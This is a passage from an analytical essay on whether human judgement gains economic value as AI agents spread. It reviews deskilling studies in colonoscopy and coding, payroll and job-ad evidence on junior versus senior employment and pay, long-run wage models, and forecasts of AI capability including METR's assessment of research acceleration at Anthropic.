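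Students who approved the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. These groups had only seven and six students, and the first group had also done better on a test beforehand. They still scored below the average of the students who wrote their own code, which suggests that practice in reviewing code can't fully replace practice in writing it. But Balepur and colleagues didn't warn students that questions would follow, and a junior developer who expects to maintain the code for two years has more reason to understand it than these students had.

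Agents may also give people practice that these experiments didn't measure. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found that developers who adopted Claude Code began working in more programming languages. About two-thirds of the increase remained when changes that credited Claude as a co-author were excluded, although developers can use AI without crediting it. The paper leaves open whether they learn the new languages or just delegate the work. A junior who finishes five projects in the time one used to take could see how five sets of decisions turn out, which might be better practice for goal-setting judgement than writing one project by hand.

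### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience. After the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, the doctors used it on some days and worked without it on others.

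In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detection were 31% lower in that period. Other differences could explain the fall, since the reason for the examination was unknown in over a third of cases. Margondai and colleagues add that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking.

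They also note that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, which is nearly the same as the 21% relative drop in the main measure, though less statistically certain. Advanced adenomas stayed level at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the study could easily have missed a 20% drop.

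In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and may pay more attention to the rest. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if nobody keeps the skills needed when the tool fails. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

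A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
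|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse after AI than before it. The 95% intervals for both groups exclude a loss as large as the Polish one. Timing may explain the difference between the studies, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may wear off once people stop using the tool, but that wouldn't help somebody who supervises agents every day.

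The trial provides less evidence about learning. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had an average of 17 months more experience with the procedure than in the first, so they might have been expected to improve. Without a comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, we can't tell whether AI slowed their learning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

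Older tools give more reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' skills in arithmetic operations and problem-solving. But they hypothesize that agents differ from calculators because an agent can also take over the decision about which sum to do. Research on pilots gives this hypothesis some support. They summarize a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues as finding that automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened pilots' ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Diagnosis and decision-making are closer than manual flying to the skills that are supposed to gain value.

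### Ways to keep people in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Van de Sande and colleagues propose something similar for doctors, with scheduled periods of work or simulation without AI. They did not test this, but the Polish data provide an unplanned test. After AI arrived, the doctors still did 648 of 1,382 examinations (47%) without it. If the fall in detection was a real loss of skill, doing almost half of their examinations unassisted didn't prevent it.

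People may also not stick to unassisted practice. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite clearer warnings. Bainbridge knew of a plant with the opposite problem, where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. Those operators were proud of their skill, whereas the participants in the pilot studies were strangers doing a paid task.

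Simulations can let people practise handling problems that rarely happen at work. In *AgentForge* (2026), 37 students practised up to four roles, including code reviewer, in a software project run by agents. The researchers assessed the platform with surveys and activity logs but had no comparison group, so the study can't show that the students became better reviewers than they would have through ordinary coursework. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems.

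There is a little evidence on teaching people to instruct AI. After one hour with the AI tutor in *Prompt Coach* (2026), 15 professional developers wrote significantly better prompts for generating code. The study did not compare the tutor with other teaching, and the exercises left out the real project context that makes most specifications difficult.

Many engineers trust working alongside senior colleagues more. *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a study of engineers who use agents at work every day, describes seniors passing on intuition and judgement through mentoring. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), which presents the views of senior practitioners, warns of an "apprenticeship crisis" if seniors work only with agents. It recommends that several people work on a task together, and that teams stop at set points to check what everyone has learnt. The warning and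 the recommendations are the practitioners' opinions, and the report gives no measurements to support them.

The tests of *AgentForge* and *Prompt Coach* each lasted no more than a few hours. To find out whether any remedy produces good senior engineers, a firm would have to assign juniors at random to different ways of working and follow them for years.

### A shortage helps those who already have the skill

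Firms used to get useful work from people while they learnt. Suppose a junior costs a firm $80,000 a year and does routine work worth $70,000, so training her costs a net $10,000. If an agent can do the same work for $5,000, her work saves the firm only $5,000, and training her now costs a net $75,000. She may also leave for a competitor once she is good. Each firm would therefore rather hire someone another firm has trained.

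The effects would take years to appear. A trade might have 1,000 experienced people, of whom 40 retire each year and are replaced by 40 juniors who have finished five years of practice. If firms halve their intake of juniors today, the number of experienced people stays at 1,000 for five years, then falls by 20 a year, reaching 800 15 years from now. If customers still spend the same total on experienced people's work, each of the remaining 800 earns 25% more than before.

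That forecast assumes that people will still need five years to become useful. In Anthropic's Claude Code data, most of the benefit of expertise came from moving beyond the novice level, so juniors might need less practice than their predecessors. Higher pay would attract more people, but they would still need somewhere to practise. Pay can also stay high for other reasons. Bainbridge observed that workers whose jobs had shrunk to monitoring insisted on high pay as the last sign of a status their work no longer justified.

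Even a real shortage can make learning the skill a worse bet for a beginner. Suppose an ordinary job pays $60,000 a year, training pays $40,000 a year for five years, and an experienced person then earns $100,000 a year for 25 years. A beginner gives up $100,000 during training. If 80% of beginners succeed and the rest return to the ordinary job, the expected gain after training is $800,000, for an expected net gain of $700,000.

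Now suppose the shortage raises experienced pay to $125,000, while the loss of practice work cuts the beginner's chance of success to 40%. People who already have the skill earn $25,000 more a year, but the beginner's expected gain falls to $550,000. At that pay, she is worse off than before the shortage whenever her chance of success is below about 49%. She also has to wait for the higher pay. If AI took over the experienced work in ten years, and pay then fell back to $60,000, she would have only five years to earn it, and her expected gain would be $30,000.

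## Do jobs and pay show these skills gaining value?

If experienced people's judgement is becoming more valuable, employers should be competing for it. Senior pay should be rising relative to junior pay, and pay should be growing faster in occupations that depend on judgement than in those that mostly involve execution. In job advertisements, employers should be asking more often for judgement and the ability to check AI's work, and they should want fewer people who only carry out tasks that others have defined.

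Economists have tested parts of this with payroll records, online career profiles and job advertisements. Most rank occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or speed up. They then compare how more and less exposed occupations have changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. After November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs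 (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025.

Older workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but didn't dismiss more of them.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of requests to Claude to estimate how often people in each occupation hand tasks over to AI and how often they work on them with AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common. For 41- to 49-year-olds, employment grew 2.4 points more where working with AI was one standard deviation more common. Mid-career and senior employment also grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. These results fit the idea that AI complements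 experience, but the gain for older workers is much smaller than the loss for young ones.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compare firms instead of occupations. Their data, which they updated in 2026, come mainly from LinkedIn profiles and cover 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters make up under 4% of the firms but employ about 16% of the workers.

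From the start of 2023, junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell relative to other firms, and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, and it continued on the same path. This counts somewhat against the argument, because if AI had made senior people more valuable to adopters, we might expect them to hire senior people faster than before.

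The job advertisements support the prediction about execution more clearly. Among employers that had adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior jobs, but not for senior ones.

### Interest rates, overhiring, taxes and schooling

Rising interest rates were one of several other changes that affected the American labour market at about the same time. The central bank began raising rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates are in fields such as construction, where AI exposure is low. In the firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues could follow from 2018, young people's employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates changes this gap to 17.8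 points. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no evidence that junior employment at firms that adopted AI reacts unusually strongly to surprise changes in interest rates.

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and a tax change that took effect in 2022 stopped American firms from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it. Both should mainly affect technology firms and programmers, but the decline looks much the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude those firms and workers. It also persists when they adjust for remote work, which may make juniors harder to train. Other researchers, however, used online profiles and found that remote work accounts for much more of the decline.

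Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 17.9 points to 9.1. One possible reason is that the pandemic disrupted students' education and left new graduates less skilled. Another is that AI replaces knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

The size of the decline also depends on the starting point. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, and young people's relative employment in them rose by about 13 points before falling by about 30, so a little under half of the fall was a return to normal. The size of the decline may also be specific to ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large government survey, although the two sources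 agree closely for professional, information and financial services.

The timing is also hard to explain, because junior employment began to fall in early 2023, when many coding tools could still only autocomplete. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If those firms expected too much of AI too soon, some of the hiring could come back. However, the shortfall in the ADP data has kept growing as agents have improved.

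The Danish data on 25,000 workers, which showed no significant effect of chatbots on earnings, give more reason for doubt. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) also uses these data to compare hiring at different workplaces up to December 2024. Young people's employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI chatbots than at those that didn't. About 43% of workplaces encouraged it. Even if each of them had seen the largest fall the estimates allow, this would explain only 0.14 percentage points of the 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment.

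The American and Danish results may both be right, because a firm that hires somebody to rebuild its work around AI is doing much more than one that lets its staff use a chatbot. The Danish records also end before agents came into wide use, so they can't show how agents have affected hiring since.

### Why a headcount is not a price

Even if AI caused the whole decline in junior hiring, that wouldn't show that judgement had become more valuable, because firms may just have less use for juniors. If a firm with 50 juniors and 50 seniors doesn't replace ten juniors who leave, seniors go from 50% to 56% of its staff, but the firm employs no more of them than before and need not pay them more.

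A general hiring slowdown can have the same effect. If a firm normally replaces a quarter of its juniors each year but only 5% of its seniors, halving all hiring for a year cuts the number of juniors by 12.5% and the number of seniors by 2.5%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered this explanation and found a similar decline in jobs that don't require a degree. In that group, people start work younger and exposed jobs depend less on hiring at ages 22 to 25, so a slowdown alone probably doesn't explain their results.

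Seniority is also a poor measure of judgement. Senior people may keep their jobs because they know the clients, or because dismissing them is expensive. Economists need to look at pay and employment together to learn whether judgement itself has gained value.

| Senior pay | Senior employment | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Firms want more senior work |
| Rises | Falls | Fewer people can do the work |
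| Steady | Steady, while junior employment falls | Firms want less junior work |
| Falls | Rises | More people can do the work |

The most convincing evidence would come from a study that tracked the same people's salaries, bonuses and shares over several years. It would compare people whose work depends heavily on judgement with colleagues of the same rank whose work is mostly execution. If pay rose faster in the first group while firms employed at least as many of them as before, demand for judgement would be the natural explanation.

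A rise in average pay is not enough to show that these skills are gaining value. If the juniors in the example earn $60,000 and the seniors $120,000, leaving ten junior posts empty raises average pay from $90,000 to about $93,300, even though nobody has had a raise.

### What has happened to pay

Pay changed much less than employment in the ADP records. Base pay followed similar paths at all ages and levels of exposure. Looking only at people who stayed with the same employer avoids the problem with averages, and their real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Among new hires, starting pay rose slightly faster for older people in exposed jobs. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which are largest in the well-paid occupations most exposed to AI, so these figures could be missing some of the reward for judgement.

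Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found larger changes. They studied knowledge-intensive industries such as finance, information and professional services, and compared occupations with high and low exposure (the 90th and 10th percentiles) within the same firm and year. By 2026, high exposure was associated with starting pay about 7.5% lower for junior posts and 3.2% lower for mid-level ones. The difference for senior posts was not statistically significant.

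If senior pay did not change, it rose by about 8% relative to junior pay because junior pay fell. That matches the prediction about relative pay, but people already in senior posts would have earned no more than before.

Pay in junior posts fell for workers over 40 too, which suggests that the kind of work a person does matters more than years of experience. The mid-level result also shows that headcounts can mislead, because the group Hosseini and Lichtinger call senior starts at associate level and so includes many of the mid-level posts in which Azar and colleagues found falling pay.

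The starting pay in this analysis is partly an estimate. The data company Revelio Labs works it out from job advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and a government survey, using details such as job title and seniority. Pay stated in the advertisements fell by 8.7% across all levels, which supports the general result but not the breakdown by seniority.

Azar and colleagues also give a reason why useful skills might not raise pay. People in highly exposed occupations became less likely to move straight to another job, by 2.8 percentage points a year, or 29% of the earlier rate. With fewer outside offers, an engineer who directs agents well has less power to bargain for a share of the gain.

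Other evidence looks more favourable to experienced workers. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compared 205 occupations and found no overall relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since late 2022. He then accounted for each occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners. The median premium is 40%, while lawyers and credit analysts have premiums above 100%.

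Among occupations with no premium, annual wage growth was 0.28 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure. The difference was close to zero at the median premium, and in the tenth of occupations with the highest premiums, growth was about 0.2 points higher. On a straight line through these estimates, more exposure goes with faster wage growth only above a premium of about 49%, which more than half of the occupations don't reach. Even in the top tenth, 0.2 points a year adds only about 0.6% to pay over three years.

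The problem with averages could produce this pattern on its own. When firms hire fewer beginners, an occupation's average wage grows faster, and the effect is largest where beginners earn much less than experienced people. Davis found the gain in occupations with that large pay gap.

In his figures for computer systems design, employment fell by 5% after late 2022 while average weekly wages rose by 16.7%, so total pay grew by about 11%. In the whole economy, employment rose by about 2.5% and wages by 7.5%, so total pay grew by about 10%. The industry's share of the country's pay therefore hardly changed, but fewer people split it. This resembles the case in the ten-hour project where customers spend the same total and fewer people do the work. Without knowing who left, we can't tell how much of the wage increase went to people who stayed.

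The Danish study comes closest to the ideal of following the same people over time. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to. But the gap was already that large before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how each group's earnings changed afterwards and ruled out an average effect on earnings larger than 2%.

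They found no effect on people who used chatbots every day, people who said they saved more than an hour a day, or people who had taken on new tasks because of AI. Some of those new tasks involved reviewing the quality of AI output or making sure it met the rules. This is the most direct test so far of whether employers pay more for verification, and up to the end of 2024 they did not. The result was the same for teachers, who don't negotiate their own pay, and for software developers and marketing staff, who mostly do, so rigid pay scales don't explain it.

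Chatbot users who changed occupation did better, with earnings that grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. They tended to move into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful. But the comparison group consists mostly of people who stayed in their occupation, and people often change occupation because the new one pays more. A comparison with non-users who also changed occupation would show more clearly what AI contributed.

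### What experts expect and what employers ask for

Pay data rarely identify particular skills, so some researchers have asked experts instead. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford audited 844 computer-based tasks from 104 American occupations between January and May 2025. They surveyed 1,500 workers who do these tasks, and had 52 AI researchers and practitioners rate how much human involvement each task needs, from 1 (an agent handles the task alone) to 5 (the agent can't function without continuous human involvement).

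Shao and colleagues then matched the tasks to general skills and ranked the skills twice, once by the average wage of the work that uses them and once by how much human involvement the experts thought necessary. Analysing data and keeping knowledge up to date ranked high on wages but much lower on human involvement. Skills in dealing with people, coordinating work and monitoring resources ranked higher on human involvement than on wages. The top ten skills for human involvement also included making decisions and judging quality, which are close to goal-setting and evaluative judgement.

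Shao and colleagues read this as an early signal that demand is shifting towards interpersonal and organisational skills. However, both rankings describe a single moment, and neither measures how many workers employers want or how pay is changing. A skill can still require people without bringing them higher pay, as happened with bank tellers and talking to customers. The ratings were also imprecise, with agreement between experts at 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

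Such ratings can also go out of date quickly. The experts rated mathematician as one of only two occupations where most tasks needed continuous human involvement. In the same year, according to Margondai and colleagues, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad on new problems. Competition problems are only a small part of mathematicians' work, but the experts had considered the field especially hard for AI.

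Job advertisements show which skills employers want and sometimes what they offer to pay. The best-known recent figure is from a 2026 job market survey by the consultancy PwC, which found that employers pay 62% more for roles that ask for AI skills by name. Smith (2026), in *The AI wage premium hit 62%*, contrasts this with the investment firm Apollo's analysis of 321 American occupations, which found that pay growth was falling behind in AI-exposed jobs. Both findings can be true, because a small number of AI specialists may earn a great deal while pay grows slowly in much larger occupations.

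The pay premium is for jobs that mention AI skills, not judgement, and those skills may not be the reason for it. The jobs may be at richer firms or need other rare abilities. Economists had the same argument about computers in the 1990s, when DiNardo and Pischke showed that German workers who used a pencil at work also earned more than those who didn't. The Danish chatbot users' 9% advantage also turned out to reflect other differences rather than their use of chatbots.

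Another PwC finding bears more directly on the argument. *The 62% Premium* reports that skills traditionally expected of senior staff make up 52% of new skill demand in the entry-level jobs most exposed to AI, compared with 7% in the least exposed. Employers seem to want more judgement from beginners. But Hosseini and Lichtinger matched the text of job advertisements to standard lists of tasks and found no measurable shift of senior tasks into junior jobs, so employers may be asking beginners for senior skills without giving them senior work.

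Employers can also ask for a skill without paying more for it. Azar and colleagues found starting pay about 7.5% lower in some jobs. If those are the same entry-level jobs that now require senior skills, employers are getting more of these skills for less money.

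## How long can the human advantage last?

If judgement does become well paid, it will stay well paid only until AI can supply it for less. Suppose two units of AI work match one hour of an experienced reviewer's judgement. While a unit costs $40, a firm will pay the reviewer at most $80 an hour, because above that it would use AI instead. Once the price of a unit falls to $10, the most it will pay her is $20 an hour, even if she is as good as ever and the firm needs far more reviewing than before.

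Better models also lower the ceiling by reducing the number of units needed. If a single $10 unit does the reviewer's hour of work, the ceiling is $10. But the ceiling includes everything the firm spends on using AI. If replacing her hour takes two units and checking each one costs $15, the firm spends $25 per unit and the ceiling is $50. Where AI can't do the work at any price, there is no ceiling, and pay depends on demand and on how many people can do the work.

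Goedecke notes that an agent now writes code for about a hundred dollars a month, and asks engineers what they do that is worth a hundred or a thousand times as much.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists expect people to keep working even if AI becomes better at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at every task. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a version in which people are to advanced AI as ants are to people. The AI might still trade with people, because time it spends on tasks they could do is time it can't spend on something else.

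Suppose an agent can write 100 functions or review 10 in an hour, and a person can write 1 or review 5. The agent is faster at both, but its lead is much smaller in reviewing, so the person should review. An hour of her work frees half an hour of the agent's time. If an hour of agent time costs $80, her hour is worth $40, and if agent time costs $6, her hour is worth $3. Comparative advantage determines which job she should take, but her pay depends on the price of agent time. She could find work at $3 an hour and still not earn enough to live on.

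If agents can do very valuable work elsewhere, their time will be expensive, which raises human workers' pay. This protects workers only while computing power is scarce. If firms can keep building data centres at a steady cost, competition will push the price of agent time down towards that cost.

In work that growth depends on, AI agents will do the reviewing as well as the producing once they can review at all. Many people assume instead that AI and humans would each specialise, leaving reviewing to people, but Restrepo (2025) explains in *We Won't be Missed* why this fails. If agents wrote ever more code while a fixed number of people reviewed it, the extra code would soon be worth very little, and moving some of the agents to reviewing would produce more.

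### What the long-run models assume

Economists have modelled how wages might change as AI approaches the ability to do all work. Todd forecasts that wages will rise before they fall, based partly on GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation across the economy. In GATE's default version, AI eventually does every task. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Its scenarios vary how complex human work can get and how fast AI moves up the ranking. Restrepo assumes that AI will be able to do every task with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing.

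| Model | Main assumption | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, default | AI eventually does every task | Rise about tenfold, then plunge in the late 2030s |
| GATE, variant | People remain necessary for 1% of tasks | Rise indefinitely |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | Human work has no maximum complexity, and AI takes over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
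| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | AI can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Korinek and Suh, aggressive AGI | AI can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Korinek and Suh, bout of automation | AI takes over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
| Restrepo | AI can do everything, and computing power grows without limit | Settle at the cost of replacing people with computing power |

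On the GATE figures, the difference between automating 99% of tasks and automating all of them is enormous. But wages can also collapse while people are still needed for some tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, labour stays scarce only while there is more capital for each task that machines can do than labour for each task that they can't. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per worker, so labour stops being scarce once machines can do 4.6 / 5.6, or 82%, of tasks. The remaining 18% don't provide enough work for everyone, so some people have to compete with machines, and the wage falls to what a machine earns. With the paper's starting values, that is about 36% of the initial wage.

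More investment moves this threshold. For labour to stay scarce when machines can do 99% of tasks, the economy needs at least 99 units of capital per worker, about 22 times the starting amount. The optimistic GATE variant therefore depends both on investment keeping up with automation and on the last 1% of tasks staying human. In the bout-of-automation scenario, investment falls behind and takes most of a decade to catch up.

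In another version of the model, workers differ in the most complex task they can do. The shrinking group who can do the most complex tasks earns more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to the machine level. The claim that judgement gains value would then be true for only a few people, and it would be misleading career advice for most.

Korinek and Suh also find that wages can grow again after a collapse if AI speeds up technological progress enough. But when they add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals or land, to the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years.

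Restrepo's model gives the wage ceiling a formula. Once AI can do a worker's most demanding task, her wage is at most

A × C,

where C is the computing power needed to replace her and A is what a unit of computing power earns. Since neither grows without limit, pay stops rising while total income continues to grow, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Workers as a group still earn at least as much as before AI. Otherwise, some of them could produce more by setting up a zone without AI and working as they used to. This argument fails if the zone has to outbid AI companies for land and energy, and it says nothing about any particular worker.

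Until AI can do her last task, she may earn far more than the ceiling. How that premium ends depends on what limits AI. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and her pay adjusts smoothly. If AI hasn't learnt the task, her pay drops suddenly when it does. Judgement looks more like the second case, because on some tests of judgement no model matches experts at any price.

Restrepo's figures support the opposite conclusion for work as a whole. He estimates the world's computing power at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18, so all the world's computers would match at most 100,000 brains. But the estimate of the world's computing power is several years old, and an agent that writes code for a hundred dollars a month evidently doesn't need as much computing power as a brain.

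Catalini and colleagues object that growth is limited by the cost of human verification, not the cost of automation, so an economy that expands unchecked AI work accumulates hidden damage. Restrepo rules this out by assuming that AI can do all work, including checking. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour remains necessary if even one essential physical task cannot be automated. That might keep electricians in work, but it would not help people whose advantage is judgement.

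### From 27 hours to a working year

None of these models predicts when AI will match people's judgement. The best-measured trend is the time horizon, which Kinniment and colleagues put at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in autumn 2028, after log₂(2,000 / 27) = 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months. Changing the assumptions moves the date less than one might expect.

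| Assumption | Months until a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 22 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 17 |
| Doubling every 6.8 months, the March 2025 estimate | 42 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 30–32 |
| 80% success, and real work needs a horizon 33 times as long | 48–50 |

Exponential growth quickly makes up for large errors, even the 33-fold gap Naam calculated, but every row assumes that the doubling continues far beyond the range METR has measured. An agent with a 2,000-hour horizon would succeed at half of the projects of that size that have checkable answers, which wouldn't mean that it could replace an employee for a year.

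Some findings suggest that agents' judgement will improve as their other skills have. Agents improved on METR's messier tasks at about the same rate as on its tidier ones, and the evaluations they designed went from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year. But models still trailed people on METR's judgement tasks in November, when their time horizons were already longer than a day.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested research judgement and found a similar result. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test then used 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers' preferences were confident. Claude Fable 5 preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With so few pairs, the margin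 of error on Fable 5's score is about 10 percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing, even on these clearer cases.

A single score can't show how fast the gap is closing. Judgement is improving, but no one has measured its doubling time, so the 22 months can't be applied to it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these dates would come sooner if AI sped up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look an outside organisation has had at this. METR spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees.

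METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, which fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

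*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If human judgement were about to limit AI research, one might expect to see signs of it at a company that uses agents this heavily. But outsiders can't check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's reputation, and the finding covers only one year.

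Other details suggest that people still contribute a lot. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a researcher who said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. We would expect this if execution and judgement are complements, since somebody has to choose among all those ideas.

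In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, while the company's models improved only about twice as fast. If research were a single chain of steps and both figures were right, the steps that AI hadn't sped up at all would have taken about 45% of the original time. Those steps may involve waiting for training runs rather than judgement, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

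METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that this counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already holds research back. He still thinks such a shortage could slow progress later.

In response to the assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. Such a system would need excellent research judgement. Cotra (2026), also responding to the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though she had not seen the assessment's unredacted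 version.

Longer-range forecasts are more spread out. In May 2023, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AGI in 5 to 20 years (between 2028 and 2043), and Korinek and Suh based their two AGI scenarios on that range. Forecasts can also change quickly. The most bullish member of Lifland's group had previously put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. With dates this uncertain, a skill that takes one year to learn is a much safer choice than one that takes ten, and Todd advises people to avoid long training.

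### The precedent of prompt engineering

Around 2024, many commentators said prompt engineering would be a lasting profession. Models then became good enough to understand ordinary requests, and people stopped talking about it. *"Taste" Will Not Save You* (Su, 2026) predicts that the same will happen to taste within two years.

Su thinks many people use "taste" to mean whatever AI can't yet do. That makes the claim that taste will stay valuable true by definition, so it doesn't help anyone choose what to learn. Others use the word to mean the ability to tell what will make a product popular. Su accepts that someone with Steve Jobs's taste will become more powerful than ever. But he has worked with many talented product managers who thought they had such taste, and in his view none did. For most people, the relevant question is whether their taste is better than AI's, and he doubts that it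 is.

Predictions about skills other than prompt engineering have failed too. Todd recalls that Frey and Osborne expected social and creative skills to resist automation, yet therapy chatbots are now among the most popular uses of AI. The prediction that physical work in unpredictable places would resist automation has held so far, since robots still lag well behind people at it.

The best reply to Su is that only part of prompt engineering faded. Korinek and Suh break the job into older tasks: defining the desired output, writing a first prompt, reading the result, evaluating it and deciding whether to try again. Better models made the wording matter less, but somebody still has to define the output and decide whether the result is good enough. On this view, skills that make up for a model's weakness lose value as the weakness disappears, while knowledge of what a particular person or firm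 wants keeps its value. Taste includes both an eye for overlapping labels, which makes up for a weakness, and knowledge of a particular person's wants, such as an app owner's preference for keeping the app simple.

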